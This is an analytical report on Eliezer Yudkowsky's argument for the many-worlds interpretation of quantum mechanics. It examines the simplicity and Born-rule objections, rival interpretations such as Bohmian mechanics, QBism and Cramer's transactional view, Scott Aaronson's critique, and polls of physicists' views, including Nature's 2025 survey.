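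### What is wrong with collapse?

In *Collapse Postulates*, Yudkowsky lists eight ways in which collapse would differ from everything else in physics. It would be the only process in quantum mechanics that

- is non-linear, unlike the Schrödinger equation;
- is non-unitary, so that it does not preserve the total squared size of the wave function;
- is discontinuous, because the wave function jumps;
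- is non-local in configuration space, meaning that the amplitude for one arrangement of the particles changes at once because of the amplitudes for very different arrangements.

It would also be the only process in all of physics that

- breaks CPT symmetry, which means that the laws stay the same if one swaps matter with antimatter, left with right, and past with future;
- turns different starting states into the same final state, so that one can't work out the past from the present;
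- happens at random;
- acts faster than light.

He adds that no collapse theory has any experimental support.

The eight items on the list are not independent, so the list is less damaging than it sounds. Any rule that picks one branch at random and deletes the others everywhere at once will have nearly all of these properties. In the kind of calculation described on the previous pages, the penalty for a collapse law depends only on its length, however many other laws it fails to resemble. The law does have to specify when collapse happens, and that adds to its length. In the textbook version, collapse happens "at measurement", which no programmer could turn into code without a definition of measurement. Physicists who have tried to supply an exact rule have ended up with objective collapse theories, which contain new constants of nature that also need describing.

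Yudkowsky also has an argument against a single world that does not depend on simplicity. Two entangled photons can be prepared so that people who measure them at the same angle always get opposite results. If one person turns her filter by 20 degrees, the two get the same result about 12 per cent of the time, however far apart they are. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that properties fixed in the photons beforehand cannot reproduce these frequencies for all choices of angle, as long as each measurement has one result and neither affects the other. So if there is only one world, something has to pass between the photons faster than light. In many-worlds, both results occur at each end, and the 12 per cent describes what the two people will find when they later meet and compare results.

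Yudkowsky concludes that any theory with a single world conflicts with special relativity, in which there is no universal "now" and distant events have no fixed order. This gives him an argument against Bohmian mechanics, which has no physical collapse. But the conflict is with the picture of space and time that relativity suggests, not with any measurement. As he acknowledges in *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, nobody could use the supposed influence between distant events to send a message.

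Yudkowsky dismisses attempts to avoid the problem by denying that the wave function is real. He calls this a "Get Out of Jail Free card" and argues that the equations could not predict so well unless they mirrored reality. He adds that Bell's theorem rules out treating quantum theory as incomplete knowledge of an underlying local, deterministic process. QBists, however, don't believe in such a process, so this last argument does not apply to them.

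### Why did so many physicists disagree?

Yudkowsky thought the case for many-worlds was clear, so he needed to explain how a whole profession had missed it. In "If Many-Worlds Had Come First", he answers that physicists happened to think of collapse first. He describes another Earth, where they applied the quantum laws to objects of every size from the beginning. Anyone there who proposed collapse would look like a crank, because collapse would be the only fundamental law that nobody had stated precisely, people would often describe it in terms of minds, and there would be no evidence to make up for either fault. On our Earth, collapse was the standard account for about thirty years before Everett suggested doing without it.

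*Collapse Postulates* offers clever support for this. The early physicists wanted to explain why measurements have one outcome, and it didn't occur to them that there might be more. Someone who only wanted to explain the Born rule could have proposed that collapse leaves many surviving worlds in the right proportions, or that it happens only when superposition reaches the size of a planet, so that the Earth collapses about once a minute. Neither idea has much of an academic following. Yudkowsky says a cynic might infer that the real purpose of collapse is to protect the intuition that there is only one of each of us. He then withdraws the remark because it attacks people's motives.

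*Many Worlds, One Best Guess* adds career pressure to the explanation. Yudkowsky had no senior physicist reviewing his papers and no tenure committee to worry about, so he felt free to say what he thought others were afraid to say.

The story of the other Earth makes a good point about the burden of proof. The date a theory was proposed is not evidence for it, and a physicist who demands a new prediction from many-worlds should demand one from collapse too. But using the story to explain why physicists disagree with Yudkowsky assumes that they are wrong, which is the point at issue. Historical accidents could explain almost any majority opinion, including correct ones. The explanation also has to account for the half-century between Everett's proposal and Yudkowsky's essay, when physicists could compare many-worlds with collapse.

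### How sure was he, and what did he concede?

Yudkowsky wrote that "Many-worlds wins outright given our current state of evidence," and said he wrote as if it were an established fact "because it is". He thought the debate should have ended fifty years earlier, that there was no rational controversy left to teach, and that future generations would conclude we were nuts to keep arguing.

Yudkowsky compares many-worlds with other claims but doesn't give it a probability. In one passage, he puts the existence of other Earths on a level with the claim that spinning black holes conserve angular momentum, which physicists have deep reasons to believe but, as far as he knew, nobody had checked. A few paragraphs later, he calls many-worlds "considerably more obvious" than the black hole claim. But he says the other worlds are not as well established as the existence of trees.

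In the same essay, Yudkowsky concedes that there might be an undiscovered law in the twentieth decimal place, and that his argument from Bell's theorem and relativity might depend on a hidden assumption. He quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, who observed that every time experimenters reach a new regime, such as very high speeds or very small sizes, they find things that lead to new theories. Yudkowsky objects only that "every time" is too strong. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim, near the end, that a single Earth would take not just an unknown law but magic. That claim depends on the relativity argument, because he thinks any law that left only one world would have to act faster than light. If that argument has a gap, an unknown law might be enough.

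The essay's title is also a weaker claim than its ending, since a best guess can still be wrong if the right theory is not among those considered.

Yudkowsky's most important concession is that he could not explain the Born rule. Many-worlds puts an observer in every branch, and he knew of no reason why the probabilities should follow the squared amplitudes rather than a simple count of those observers.

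Hanson had suggested that very small branches might get disturbed by leakage from larger ones, and that the worlds left intact would show the right frequencies. Yudkowsky liked this proposal because it needed no new physics. He was suspicious of Deutsch and Wallace's attempt to derive the Born rule from decision theory, by asking how a rational person should bet if she knows that she is about to branch. Someone who cares only about the branches in which he wins a quantum lottery should still expect, in some sense, to wake up having lost, and Yudkowsky thought that this expectation was what needed explaining.

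Yudkowsky's own idea involved people who could split their minds into copies and merge them again. If probabilities came from counting copies, these people could make themselves win a lottery by arranging to split into a trillion copies whenever they won, and merging afterwards. The Born rule does not allow this trick, and Yudkowsky believed that it was the only rule that didn't. He found this interesting but noted that it did not explain the rule.

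The question is still open. Lluís Masanes, Thomas Galley and Markus Müller have argued that the rules for measurement follow from the rest of quantum theory, given an assumption about how experimenters can estimate states. Kent disputes this in *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant*.

Yudkowsky hoped for a solution without new fundamental laws, perhaps from a better understanding of how to count observers, but he accepted that he could not rule one out. A new law would reduce many-worlds' 20-bit advantage, because a collapse law already fixes the probability of each possible outcome as well as leaving only one. If many-worlds needed 15 bits of its own to get the probabilities right, its advantage would fall to 5 bits, and the odds in its favour would fall from about a million to one to 32 to one.

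## Does the simplicity argument establish many-worlds?

That last calculation assumes that the Born rule can be added to many-worlds later, with about 15 more bits. Mitchell Porter, a persistent critic of the physics series, objected in 2008 that the Born probabilities contain all the predictive content of quantum mechanics. If he is right, a theory without them is unfinished, and nobody can yet say how long its finished program will be.

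### What does many-worlds predict without the Born rule?

Suppose an experimenter measures atoms with amplitudes of √(1/3) for up and √(2/3) for down. About a third come out up. Someone who counts branches equally expects half, so each atom provides about 0.08 bits of evidence against equal counting and in favour of the Born rule. About 245 atoms are enough to cancel a 20-bit advantage in prior probability. Many-worlds with equal counting therefore fails quickly, and many-worlds with no rule for probabilities gives no frequencies to compare with the results. Many-worlds fits the results as well as textbook quantum mechanics does, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, only if it already includes the Born rule.

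The best reply is that collapse doesn't explain the Born rule either. Textbooks state the rule without deriving it, so both programs must contain it and its length cancels in the comparison. In a later exchange with Porter, Yudkowsky argued that the open question is which physics without collapse will explain the rule, and that doubt about the answer should not become belief in a single world. He compared this to biology, where an unsolved problem about natural selection is no reason to invoke God.

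This reply would settle the matter if the rule meant the same thing in both theories. In a collapse theory, only one of two outcomes will happen, so a probability of one third has its usual meaning. In many-worlds both outcomes happen, so someone has to explain what a probability of one third means there.

Everett offered an answer in 1957. He looked for a way to weight branches so that a branch's weight always equals the total weight of the branches it later splits into, and found that only the squared amplitudes work. This suggests that the rule takes very few bits to specify, because there is only one candidate. But it doesn't explain why anyone should expect to be in a branch with a large weight. A commenter on LessWrong called Everett's requirement an extra law of physics, and another replied that it was already part of quantum mechanics.

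David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to fill this gap with the theory of rational choice. Their argument starts with two bets on an atom that has equal amplitudes for up and down. One bet pays a prize on up, and the other pays the same prize on down. Either way, there will be a branch with the prize and a branch without it, with equal amplitudes. If amplitudes and prizes are all that matter, a rational person must value the two bets equally, so she gives each outcome a weight of one half.

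Suppose instead that the atom has an amplitude of √(1/3) for up and √(2/3) for down, and that the prize is on down. Someone in the down branch then makes another measurement, which has two equally weighted results and doesn't affect the prize. This splits the down branch into two, each with an amplitude of √(2/3) × 1/√2 = √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal amplitude and two contain the prize, so the bet is worth two thirds of the prize, in agreement with the Born rule.

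The argument assumes that she doesn't care about extra splitting when it leaves the prizes alone. Someone who counted branches equally would care, because the extra measurement raises one outcome's share of the branches from one in two to two in three. Wallace answers that decoherence doesn't produce a definite number of branches, so there is nothing to count. That is a good answer to branch counting, but critics also ask why rationality forbids her to care about something else, such as how bad things are in the worst branch. They also suspect that the reasoning is circular. Decoherence never reduces interference to exactly zero, and physicists who ignore the tiny remainder seem to assume that tiny amplitudes have tiny probabilities. Even if she ought to bet this way, it is unclear how that explains the frequencies recorded in past experiments, which is close to Yudkowsky's own complaint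 about the derivation.

Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal still counts worlds equally but counts fewer of them. If physicists measure 300 of the one-third atoms, most of the resulting branches contain about 150 ups, because there are more ways to arrange 150 ups than 100. But a branch with 150 ups has a squared amplitude about 10^15 times smaller than one with 100. If leakage from larger branches wipes out the observers in every branch below a certain size, the Born frequencies could be typical of the surviving branches.

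There are always more small branches than large ones, so most survivors are just above the cutoff, and Hanson's proposal gives the right frequencies only if the cutoff is in the right place. Nobody has shown in a realistic model that it is. The Schrödinger equation is also linear, so the small branch evolves exactly as it would if the large one were absent. Whether its observers stop existing when a larger branch overlaps them depends partly on what an observer is. Porter complained that the proposal turned vagueness about observers and worlds "into a virtue".

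The Born rule is therefore no reason to prefer collapse. But it does mean that Yudkowsky was comparing the textbook theory with an unfinished version of many-worlds, and his argument works only if the finished version is about as short. Everett's result makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

### What does the program have to print?

The Born rule matters even more for Solomonoff induction, the source of Yudkowsky's simplicity prior. Solomonoff induction considers programs that output a sequence of observations, so a program that accurately describes the universe must also output those observations.

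Suppose a physicist measures 100 atoms, each with equal amplitudes for up and down, and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. Her notebook contains one of 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible strings. A typical string has no description much shorter than itself.

A program for the collapse theory can evolve the wave function and delete one branch after each measurement, but it can't compute which results she got. It has to contain them, which takes 100 bits. A many-worlds program computes every branch, so it doesn't need any random results. But printing every branch would not reproduce her notebook, so the program has to specify which branch is hers. There are 2^100 branches, so this also takes 100 bits.

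| Part of the program | Collapse | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger equation and starting state | *L* bits | *L* bits |
| Which results she saw | 100 bits for the random outcomes | 100 bits for the address of her branch |
| What remains | a rule for when to delete branches, and how | a rule for finding an observer and following her from branch to branch |

In another version of Solomonoff induction, programs assign probabilities to observations instead of printing the observations. With the Born rule, both theories assign her notebook a probability of 1 in 2^100, so they receive the same 100-bit penalty.

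So many-worlds gains nothing by avoiding randomness. Its advantage, if it has one, is in the last row of the table, where it is much less obvious. A program that follows one observer has to keep track of her earlier results to predict the next one. The easiest way to do this is to drop the parts of the wave function in which she saw something else, which is also what a program for textbook collapse does.

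A LessWrong commenter with a doctorate in physics said he had tried to estimate the complexity of the interpretations and wished someone would calculate it numerically. In his experience, the code for any interpretation has a complicated step that evolves the Schrödinger equation, followed by a trivial step that applies the Born rule. Another commenter argued that collapse needs additional non-local algorithms, which must be very complicated. The physicist replied that calculations don't need them.

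In a similar exchange, a defender of many-worlds pointed out that physicists who drop the other branches in a calculation may only be restricting their attention to one branch. This is correct, but it is also a problem for the simplicity argument, because the same code can mean either that the other branches are gone or that they are somewhere else. We therefore can't use the length of the code to decide between the two.

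Yudkowsky's defenders could instead apply the simplicity prior to the laws of the universe and treat the observer's location separately. Many-worlds would then regain its advantage over any theory with an added collapse law. This is a reasonable way to think about physics, and probably closer to what most people mean by a simple theory. But it is no longer Solomonoff induction, so it needs a separate defence. Objective collapse theories do worse under either method, because they need new constants as well as a new process.

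The answer also depends on the programming language. Switching languages provably changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Enough evidence separating two theories would eventually outweigh that difference, but here no such evidence comes in. A translator could easily be hundreds of bits long, and someone could design a language in which collapse is a single command and the 20-bit advantage disappears.

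Nobody can compute the lengths of the shortest programs, either. A working program gives an upper limit, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter one doesn't exist. Writing out the two programs and measuring their lengths, as Yudkowsky proposes, would therefore compare only upper limits, and the true difference might be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

One reply is that this objection proves too much, because nobody can compute the length of the grue hypothesis about emeralds either, and we still reject it. People recognise needless complications without a calculation, and a physical collapse that happens at no stated time looks like one. This is a fair defence of the ordinary argument from simplicity, which probably does make physical collapse the less likely theory. But it doesn't support odds of a million to one, which came from the calculation, or show that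 we should ignore how much memory a theory needs. As another commenter noted, priors like Solomonoff's count code and ignore memory, but there are other priors, including some that penalise programs for long running times.

### Which rivals did the series leave out?

Even a perfect measure of simplicity can only rank the theories someone gives it. In a 2012 post, "Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence", Porter argued that the series gave readers a false choice. His main complaint was about the claim that many-worlds is *obviously* correct. He first said that Yudkowsky had reduced the debate to Everett against Bohr, then changed this to Everett against collapse, because Bohr didn't think the wave function was a physical thing.

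This matters because many physicists who talk about collapse don't mean a physical process, and some use the word to avoid taking a position on what happens between measurements. The blog post *What's the difference between Copenhagen and Everett?* reduces the difference to whether measurement needs its own fundamental rule. It treats this as a separate question from whether dropping the rule commits anyone to many worlds.

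Porter wanted a simple counterexample, so he chose a family of theories that the series doesn't discuss. In the physicist John Cramer's transactional interpretation, causes run both forwards and backwards in time. A source sends a wave into the future, possible absorbers send waves back to the source, and one of these exchanges is completed. There is a single world, and nothing is ever really in two states at once. Porter did not endorse this interpretation, but he argued that many-worlds had no clear advantage over it, which was enough to show that many-worlds had more than one rival.

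Commenters replied with an objection from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. A particle has equal chances of taking path A or path B. One detector is on path A, with a second behind it. If the first detector hasn't fired by the time the particle should have reached it, the second swings over to path B, where it always detects the particle. According to Cramer's theory, the strength of the wave that the second detector sends back should correspond to a probability of one half. But the second detector is on path B only when the particle is certain to arrive there. The commenter who described this knew of no adequate answer.

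Yudkowsky had raised a different problem in his earlier exchange with Porter. When people measure two entangled photons far apart, he asked, does one result come first and influence the other, or do they have a common cause? If one result comes first, this conflicts with relativity's picture of time. A common cause would have to be of a new kind, and the theory should lose probability for the added complexity. He also asked why the wave function should be real enough to run a quantum computer but not real enough to contain people. Porter answered the first question by suggesting that we treat all of space and time together and look for a consistent whole. He described a quantum computer as a pattern of causes running both forward and backward in time, with only one history that actually happens.

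These answers are at least as unfinished as many-worlds, since Porter acknowledged that he had not seen anyone derive the Born rule from theories of this type. Yudkowsky is entitled to give them a low probability. But Porter also identified the assumption on which Yudkowsky's argument depends, that an atom in superposition is really in both states. Yudkowsky reasons from small things in superposition to large things in superposition, and from there to many worlds. If the superposition is instead some unusual form of uncertainty about one state, larger objects inherit that uncertainty and there is nothing to branch.

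The QBists are in a stronger position than Cramer here, since they treat the wave function as a person's expectations and don't need a new mechanism. Commenters raised QBism under the original essays, and it avoids every item on Yudkowsky's list of problems with collapse. It also avoids his simplicity calculation, because QBists don't offer a program for the world that could be compared with his. The best reply is that this is a serious omission. Everett, Bohm and Cramer all say what an atom is doing between measurements, while the QBists say very little about it. That is a good reason to prefer many-worlds, but it depends on what a theory should explain rather than on counting bits.

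Yudkowsky did respond to Bohmian mechanics, one of the rivals Porter accused him of ignoring. In comments, he objected that it needs particles as well as a complete wave function, and that it needs faster-than-light influences. The first objection is a proper simplicity argument, because if the wave function is real and never collapses, it already contains all the branches, and the particles are an addition. Some Bohmians answer that the wave function is a law of motion for the particles and doesn't contain anything. This brings back Porter's question of whether the wave function describes something that exists.

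Porter also objected that many-worlds had no formulation that fits relativity. This objection is weak because, as several commenters told him, quantum field theory combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and uses superposition in the same way.

The simplicity argument does well against physical collapse and reasonably well against Bohmian mechanics, but it leaves out the other rivals to many-worlds.

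### One discovery away

Scott Aaronson accepts much more of Yudkowsky's case than Porter does. In his 2012 essay comparing many-worlds with Copernican astronomy, Aaronson agrees that many-worlds is the plain reading of quantum mechanics if one applies the theory to the whole universe and assumes that nothing new will turn up. He also agrees that the extra worlds don't violate Occam's razor, and finds all the concrete alternatives contrived. But he objects that the inference is "brittle".

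He gives two reasons for treating many-worlds differently from the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. The main one is that we know what sort of discovery would overturn it. Physicists might find a real collapse process, a loss of interference that is irreversible for some fundamental reason, or a physical origin for the Born rule. Any of these could make it reasonable to treat our branch as special. It is very hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system.

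Aaronson once dismissed collapse as too ugly to consider, but he became agnostic, largely because of gravity. In general relativity, an object in two places at once should produce two different spacetime geometries at once, and physicists know how to combine gravity with the linearity of quantum mechanics only in special cases. He mentions a proposed experiment by Dirk Bouwmeester and others that would put a small object into such a superposition. He expected it to confirm quantum mechanics, but if the interference failed to appear, that one experiment would rule out the parallel worlds.

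He had bet $100,000 that the laws of physics allow large-scale quantum computing, so he was willing to extend quantum mechanics. But many-worlds requires quantum mechanics to remain linear for everyday objects and for the geometry of the whole universe, and he wrote that he "wouldn't give much more informative odds than 50/50" on that.

Those odds limit confidence in many-worlds. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of many-worlds if linearity holds at every scale, and 20 per cent sure that the other branches would survive if it fails. With even odds on linearity, their overall confidence in many-worlds is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 60 per cent. Even a simplicity argument that is nearly conclusive within existing physics therefore leaves a lot of doubt.

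Yudkowsky's best reply is his argument about the twentieth decimal place, and I think he is right to reject an arbitrary exception to the equation. But gravity gives physicists a reason to suspect this particular exception. It isn't a very strong reason, since something has to change when physicists combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, and it could be general relativity. String theory and most other approaches leave quantum mechanics linear. Aaronson doesn't derive his even odds from anything, and someone could reasonably put the chance of linearity at 80 or 90 per cent, but reaching 99.9 per cent would take another argument.

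An exchange in the comments shows that other parts of the dispute also depend on philosophy. The novelist Greg Egan suggested that gravity might destroy interference through something like ordinary decoherence, without any collapse. Aaronson agreed, but said that if the loss were truly irreversible, linear evolution would be "on its throne only as a ceremonial monarch". He argued that we could then explain everything we experience without mentioning our copies, so he would no longer feel forced to believe in them. Yudkowsky's spaceship example addresses this argument, since he thinks branches don't vanish when they become impossible to reach. Aaronson and Yudkowsky would therefore probably still disagree even if experimenters found this kind of irreversibility.

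Aaronson's other reason concerns the charge that belief in a single world is parochial. Someone who flew high above the solar system would see that the Earth is one planet among several, but nobody can look at the branches from outside in the same way. The closest equivalent would be to put a person into a superposition of two brain states and then show interference between them. Aaronson was not sure that this is possible even in principle for a conscious being, because consciousness might require irreversible decoherence. A commenter suggested that an outsider could simulate the physics on a computer and inspect every branch.

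This second reason is weaker than the first. It is a reply to people who accuse their opponents of self-centredness, but the simplicity argument doesn't depend on anyone standing outside the universe.

In a 2021 post quoted in *An instrumentalist Everettian* (2021), Aaronson wrote that one could call even him a "Many-Worlder", but only in a limited sense. In fifteen years of teaching, he had found Everett's picture to be the best "crutch" for most students, because it was closest to a straightforward picture of the equations.

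### Did Yudkowsky get the physics right?

In 2012 a LessWrong reader, prompted by Porter, asked on Physics StackExchange what errors someone would learn from the series. Users of the site can vote on answers, so this was an informal review by whoever chose to take part.

The reviewers found little wrong. The most popular early answer came from Ron Maimon, a self-taught contributor who favoured many-worlds himself. He had skimmed most of the essays and found no glaring errors, but thought they were far too long for the insight they contained. Another respondent noted that Yudkowsky gave the factor for light reflecting from a mirror as *i*, when it is −1 for an ordinary silvered mirror. A physicist replied on LessWrong that only relative phases matter and that one could build a device with exactly Yudkowsky's numbers.

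That physicist thought very little in the series was wrong, but said that anyone who believed they had learned quantum mechanics from it was a fool. Another reader with a doctorate broadly agreed, but thought the advocacy of many-worlds made the series less useful.

Readers have found other mistakes since:

- Yudkowsky claims that Liouville's theorem stops a wave function from becoming more concentrated. A commenter who went through the series looking for errors pointed out that quantum mechanics works equally well backwards in time, so anything that can spread out can also draw together.
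- He credits Everett's 1957 paper with proposing "macroscopic decoherence". The paper doesn't mention decoherence, which physicists worked out from the 1970s onwards.
- His half-silvered mirrors multiply the amplitude by 1 or by *i*, without the factor of 1/√2 that keeps the total probability at one. The discussion of *a new intro to quantum physics with the math fixed* deals with this missing constraint, called unitarity.

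The missing factor can lead to wrong answers. Suppose a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, and one of the two paths leads to a second half-silvered mirror. The three detectors should fire with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With Yudkowsky's numbers, all three amplitudes have the same size, so a reader would get 1/3 for each. His own examples mostly avoid the problem because their paths meet equal numbers of mirrors. A defender replied that commenters had noticed the gap more than ten years earlier, that at least one reader had corrected for it without help, and that Yudkowsky would surely have passed a test on it in 2008.

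None of these errors damages the argument for many-worlds. The second comes closest, because a critic has used it to argue that Everett's simple theory has no proper worlds, while the version with decoherence has worlds but isn't simple. But decoherence follows from the Schrödinger equation, so it isn't an extra law. The critic is right that it takes further work to say where one world ends and another begins.

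Aaronson also answered the StackExchange question. He had enjoyed the series and thought Yudkowsky's approach was "exactly what you should and must do" to explain quantum mechanics to people who aren't physicists. Both of his criticisms concerned the claim that the debate between many-worlds and Copenhagen is completely one-sided.

One of them was about mixed states. The wave functions in this report so far have been pure states, which describe a system as completely as quantum mechanics allows. Physicists nearly always deal with mixed states, which also include ordinary ignorance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and prepares an atom as up or down depending on the result, without telling you which. The correct description of the atom is then a mixed state. Now suppose the atom is half of an entangled pair and you have no access to its partner. The correct description is exactly the same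 mixed state, and no measurement on your atom alone could distinguish the two cases. In the coin case, the state reflects your lack of information, but in the entangled case, many-worlders would say that it reflects a physical fact about the pair.

Aaronson, paraphrasing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, said that mixed states scramble subjective probabilities and objective amplitudes into one omelette. He added that if he had known only about pure states, he might also have thought it was nonsense to call quantum states "states of knowledge". This explains how a competent physicist can see quantum states as states of knowledge without making an elementary mistake. It doesn't show that the wave function is only in the mind, and plenty of physicists understand mixed states and still believe in many worlds. Aaronson himself resists choosing between the two views. When asked whether quantum states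 are in the world or only in our heads, he replies by asking whether basketball games really exist, or whether the phrase just summarises what we know about a lot of quarks and leptons.

The review therefore supports Yudkowsky's explanation of the physics. But it covered textbook material, such as the algebra of mirrors, and did not check whether the simplest theory is true.

### A smaller claim

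Rob Bensinger, who edited *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, has defended Yudkowsky by interpreting his claim narrowly. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he was confident of many-worlds if it means only that objective collapse is false and that the whole wave function is in some important sense real. He believed this was what Yudkowsky meant. On this reading, Yudkowsky never claimed that decoherence explains the Born rule or that worlds are basic ingredients of nature. Bensinger suggested that "Much World Interpretation" would be a better name, since the claim is about how much exists and doesn't require dividing it into separate worlds.

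This version avoids several of the objections. Someone can believe that the wave function is real and never collapses without knowing where the probabilities come from, so the failures of Deutsch, Wallace and Hanson would not refute it. It also doesn't matter that nobody can count the branches or say exactly when they separate, because something can be real without having exact boundaries, as a mountain is.

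This reading of the 2008 essays is partly right. Yudkowsky openly said that the Born rule was unexplained, and most of his arguments are against collapse. But he also wrote about other Earths with other people on them, and said that it would take magic to leave only one Earth. Critics who answered these stronger claims were not misreading him.

The smaller claim still faces the other objections. Aaronson's applies in full, because a discovery of physical collapse would refute half of the claim. QBists and supporters of Cramer's theory deny the other half, and simplicity alone doesn't show that they are wrong. The Solomonoff problem also remains, because a program that prints the physicist's notebook is the same whether or not the discarded branches are real.

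A theory that Yudkowsky rejected also meets Bensinger's two conditions. In one version of Bohmian mechanics, the wave function is physically real and never collapses. To rule this version out, Yudkowsky still needs his objections to its extra particles and faster-than-light influences.

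## What do physicists believe, and can experiment decide?

Yudkowsky thought that many physicists already agreed with him. In 2008 he wrote that his realist view, on which the equations of quantum mechanics describe something that exists, was probably the majority view among theoretical physicists. He went further in a 2012 LessWrong discussion, after a critic asked how rational it was to think you had proved most physicists wrong without ever showing any of them the proof. Yudkowsky replied that by some polls a majority of theoretical physicists already believed in many-worlds. Elsewhere in the discussion he claimed a plurality and possibly a majority.

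Wave-function realism and many-worlds are separate claims that need different evidence. A supporter of Bohmian mechanics or objective collapse can be as much of a realist about the wave function as Everett was, so a majority for realism would not show that most physicists accept many-worlds.

### Counting physicists

The best-known figure for physicists' support of many-worlds, 58 per cent, is weak evidence of what the whole profession believes. In the 2012 discussion, Mitchell Porter traced it to a note in a book by the physicist Frank Tipler, who cited an unpublished poll from 1991. Tipler reported that Richard Feynman, Stephen Hawking and Murray Gell-Mann had said yes to many-worlds, and he listed Steven Weinberg as another believer. Porter pointed out that Gell-Mann's latest paper described a single history, that Weinberg's was about objective collapse, and that Feynman had never gone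 on record about many-worlds anywhere else.

Physicists' impressions of what their colleagues believe are not much better evidence. Michael Nielsen (2004), in *The interpretation of quantum mechanics*, responded to a blog post by the physicist Sean Carroll claiming that most working physicists accept many-worlds. Nielsen suspected that the post, dated the start of April, might be a joke. He warned that physicists spend their time in small communities and easily mistake the local opinion for the general one. He remembered a 1998 conference in Cambridge where a many-worlder asked an audience of about 200 for a show of hands. Many-worlds got somewhat fewer votes than Copenhagen and decoherence, though Nielsen cautioned that his memory of the vote was six years old.

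Two other conference polls are better documented. Max Tegmark, a physicist who favours many-worlds, polled a quantum mechanics workshop in 1997. Maximilian Schlosshauer, Johannes Kofler and Anton Zeilinger put 16 multiple-choice questions to people at a 2011 conference in Austria, and published the answers in 2013. According to MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013), the respondents were physicists, philosophers and mathematicians. In 2025 the journal Nature ran a much larger survey.

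| Poll | Who answered | Answers | Copenhagen | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 1997 | people at one workshop | 48 | 27% | 17% |
| Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2011 | people at one conference | 33 | 42% | 18% |
| Nature, 2025 | mostly authors of recent papers involving quantum mechanics | 1,101 | 36% | 15% |

Many-worlds trails Copenhagen in all three polls. The early polls are too small to show a trend, since 18 per cent of 33 people is six people. Quantum Frontiers' *A poll on the foundations of quantum theory* (2013) said that people at such a conference are unusually passionate about foundations, and that many of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* noted that nobody in the 2011 poll chose Bohmian mechanics, and said that such surveys are mostly for fun.

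The Nature survey deserves more weight. The journal emailed more than 15,000 researchers and also invited the people attending a centenary meeting on Heligoland (Gibney 2025, *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*). Views that treat quantum mechanics as being about information came second with 17 per cent, just ahead of many-worlds. Bohmian mechanics got 7 per cent and spontaneous collapse theories 4 per cent. Nature later acknowledged that it should not have combined many-worlds and "consistent histories", a different interpretation, in one option. The mistake probably made little difference, because only three people wrote in that they preferred consistent histories, and none of them had chosen the combined option.

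On a separate question about the wave function, 36 per cent of 1,014 respondents said that it represents physical reality, partially (19 per cent) or completely (17 per cent). 47 per cent called it a mathematical tool, and 8 per cent said it describes our beliefs about outcomes. This realist view has more than twice as much support as many-worlds, but it is also a minority view.

Yudkowsky was talking about theoretical physicists, but the survey also covered experimenters. Among theorists, 33 per cent favoured Copenhagen, compared with almost half of experimenters. To lead among theorists, many-worlds would need more than a third of them, over twice its share of all respondents. That is possible but seems unlikely. A 2025 survey can't establish what physicists thought in 2008 or 2012, although the older polls give no sign of a majority that has since disappeared.

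However, Yudkowsky was right to reject the accusation that prompted his reply. He did not invent many-worlds, and since about one in seven respondents prefer it, it is an ordinary minority position in physics.

### How sure are they?

Yudkowsky thought many-worlds had won outright. When Nature asked respondents how confident they were in their choice, only 24 per cent said they thought their chosen interpretation was correct. The others called it adequate, a useful tool, or just the best one they knew of.

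In *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, physics forum member DrChinese gave the share of respondents to Nature's survey who chose each interpretation and were confident of it. For many-worlds, this was about 3 per cent of all respondents, or roughly a fifth of its supporters. The proportion of supporters who were confident was similar for Copenhagen (6 out of 36) and much higher for Bohmian mechanics (3 out of 7). These are rounded numbers from small groups, but they suggest that most physicists who prefer many-worlds would not agree with Yudkowsky that the debate should be over.

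The answers to another question help explain why. Asked whether there is a boundary between quantum and classical objects, 45 per cent said no and 45 per cent said yes. Denying the boundary is close to the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the same equation applies to objects of every size. Three times as many people denied it as chose many-worlds. Presumably, some of those who denied it but did not choose many-worlds think the equation applies everywhere without believing that it describes what exists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's feature with some extra results, reports that 48 per cent of respondents said it was meaningless to ask whether an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits, while 31 per cent said that it does.

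Three quarters of respondents also expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, although most thought parts of it would survive. Aaronson complains that the inference to many-worlds is brittle because quantum mechanics might be replaced.

### What can a poll show?

Nature received replies from at most about 7 per cent of the people it emailed. Physicists who never think about interpretations had little reason to answer, and CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) suggests that the survey may have missed many of them. The labels are also an unreliable guide to what physicists think exists. Of the large group who chose Copenhagen, 29 per cent said the wave function is real and 63 per cent said it is only information.

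A poll can refute a claim about what physicists believe, but it is much weaker evidence about physics. At the Cambridge show of hands, the physicist Asher Peres drew huge applause when he asked who thought that a democratic vote decides the laws of physics. Expert opinion is normally informative because experts have weighed evidence that outsiders haven't. Here the experts agree on the experimental evidence, and many have not studied the arguments about what it means.

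The survey supports part of Yudkowsky's explanation for why physicists disagreed with him, which was that many held on to Copenhagen out of habit. Only 20 per cent of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen, and several specialists told Gibney that its supporters hadn't examined it. But not everyone who rejects Copenhagen adopts many-worlds. Some move to Bohmian mechanics or to views based on information.

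The survey gives less support to another of his explanations. In 2012 he said that many physicists toned down their contempt for Copenhagen because senior colleagues had grown up believing it. If fear of older colleagues were hiding a majority for many-worlds, one would expect that majority to show up in a survey that published its data anonymously, especially among young physicists. But many-worlds got only 15 per cent, and CERN Courier reports that views varied at every career stage.

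### Which theories can an experiment separate?

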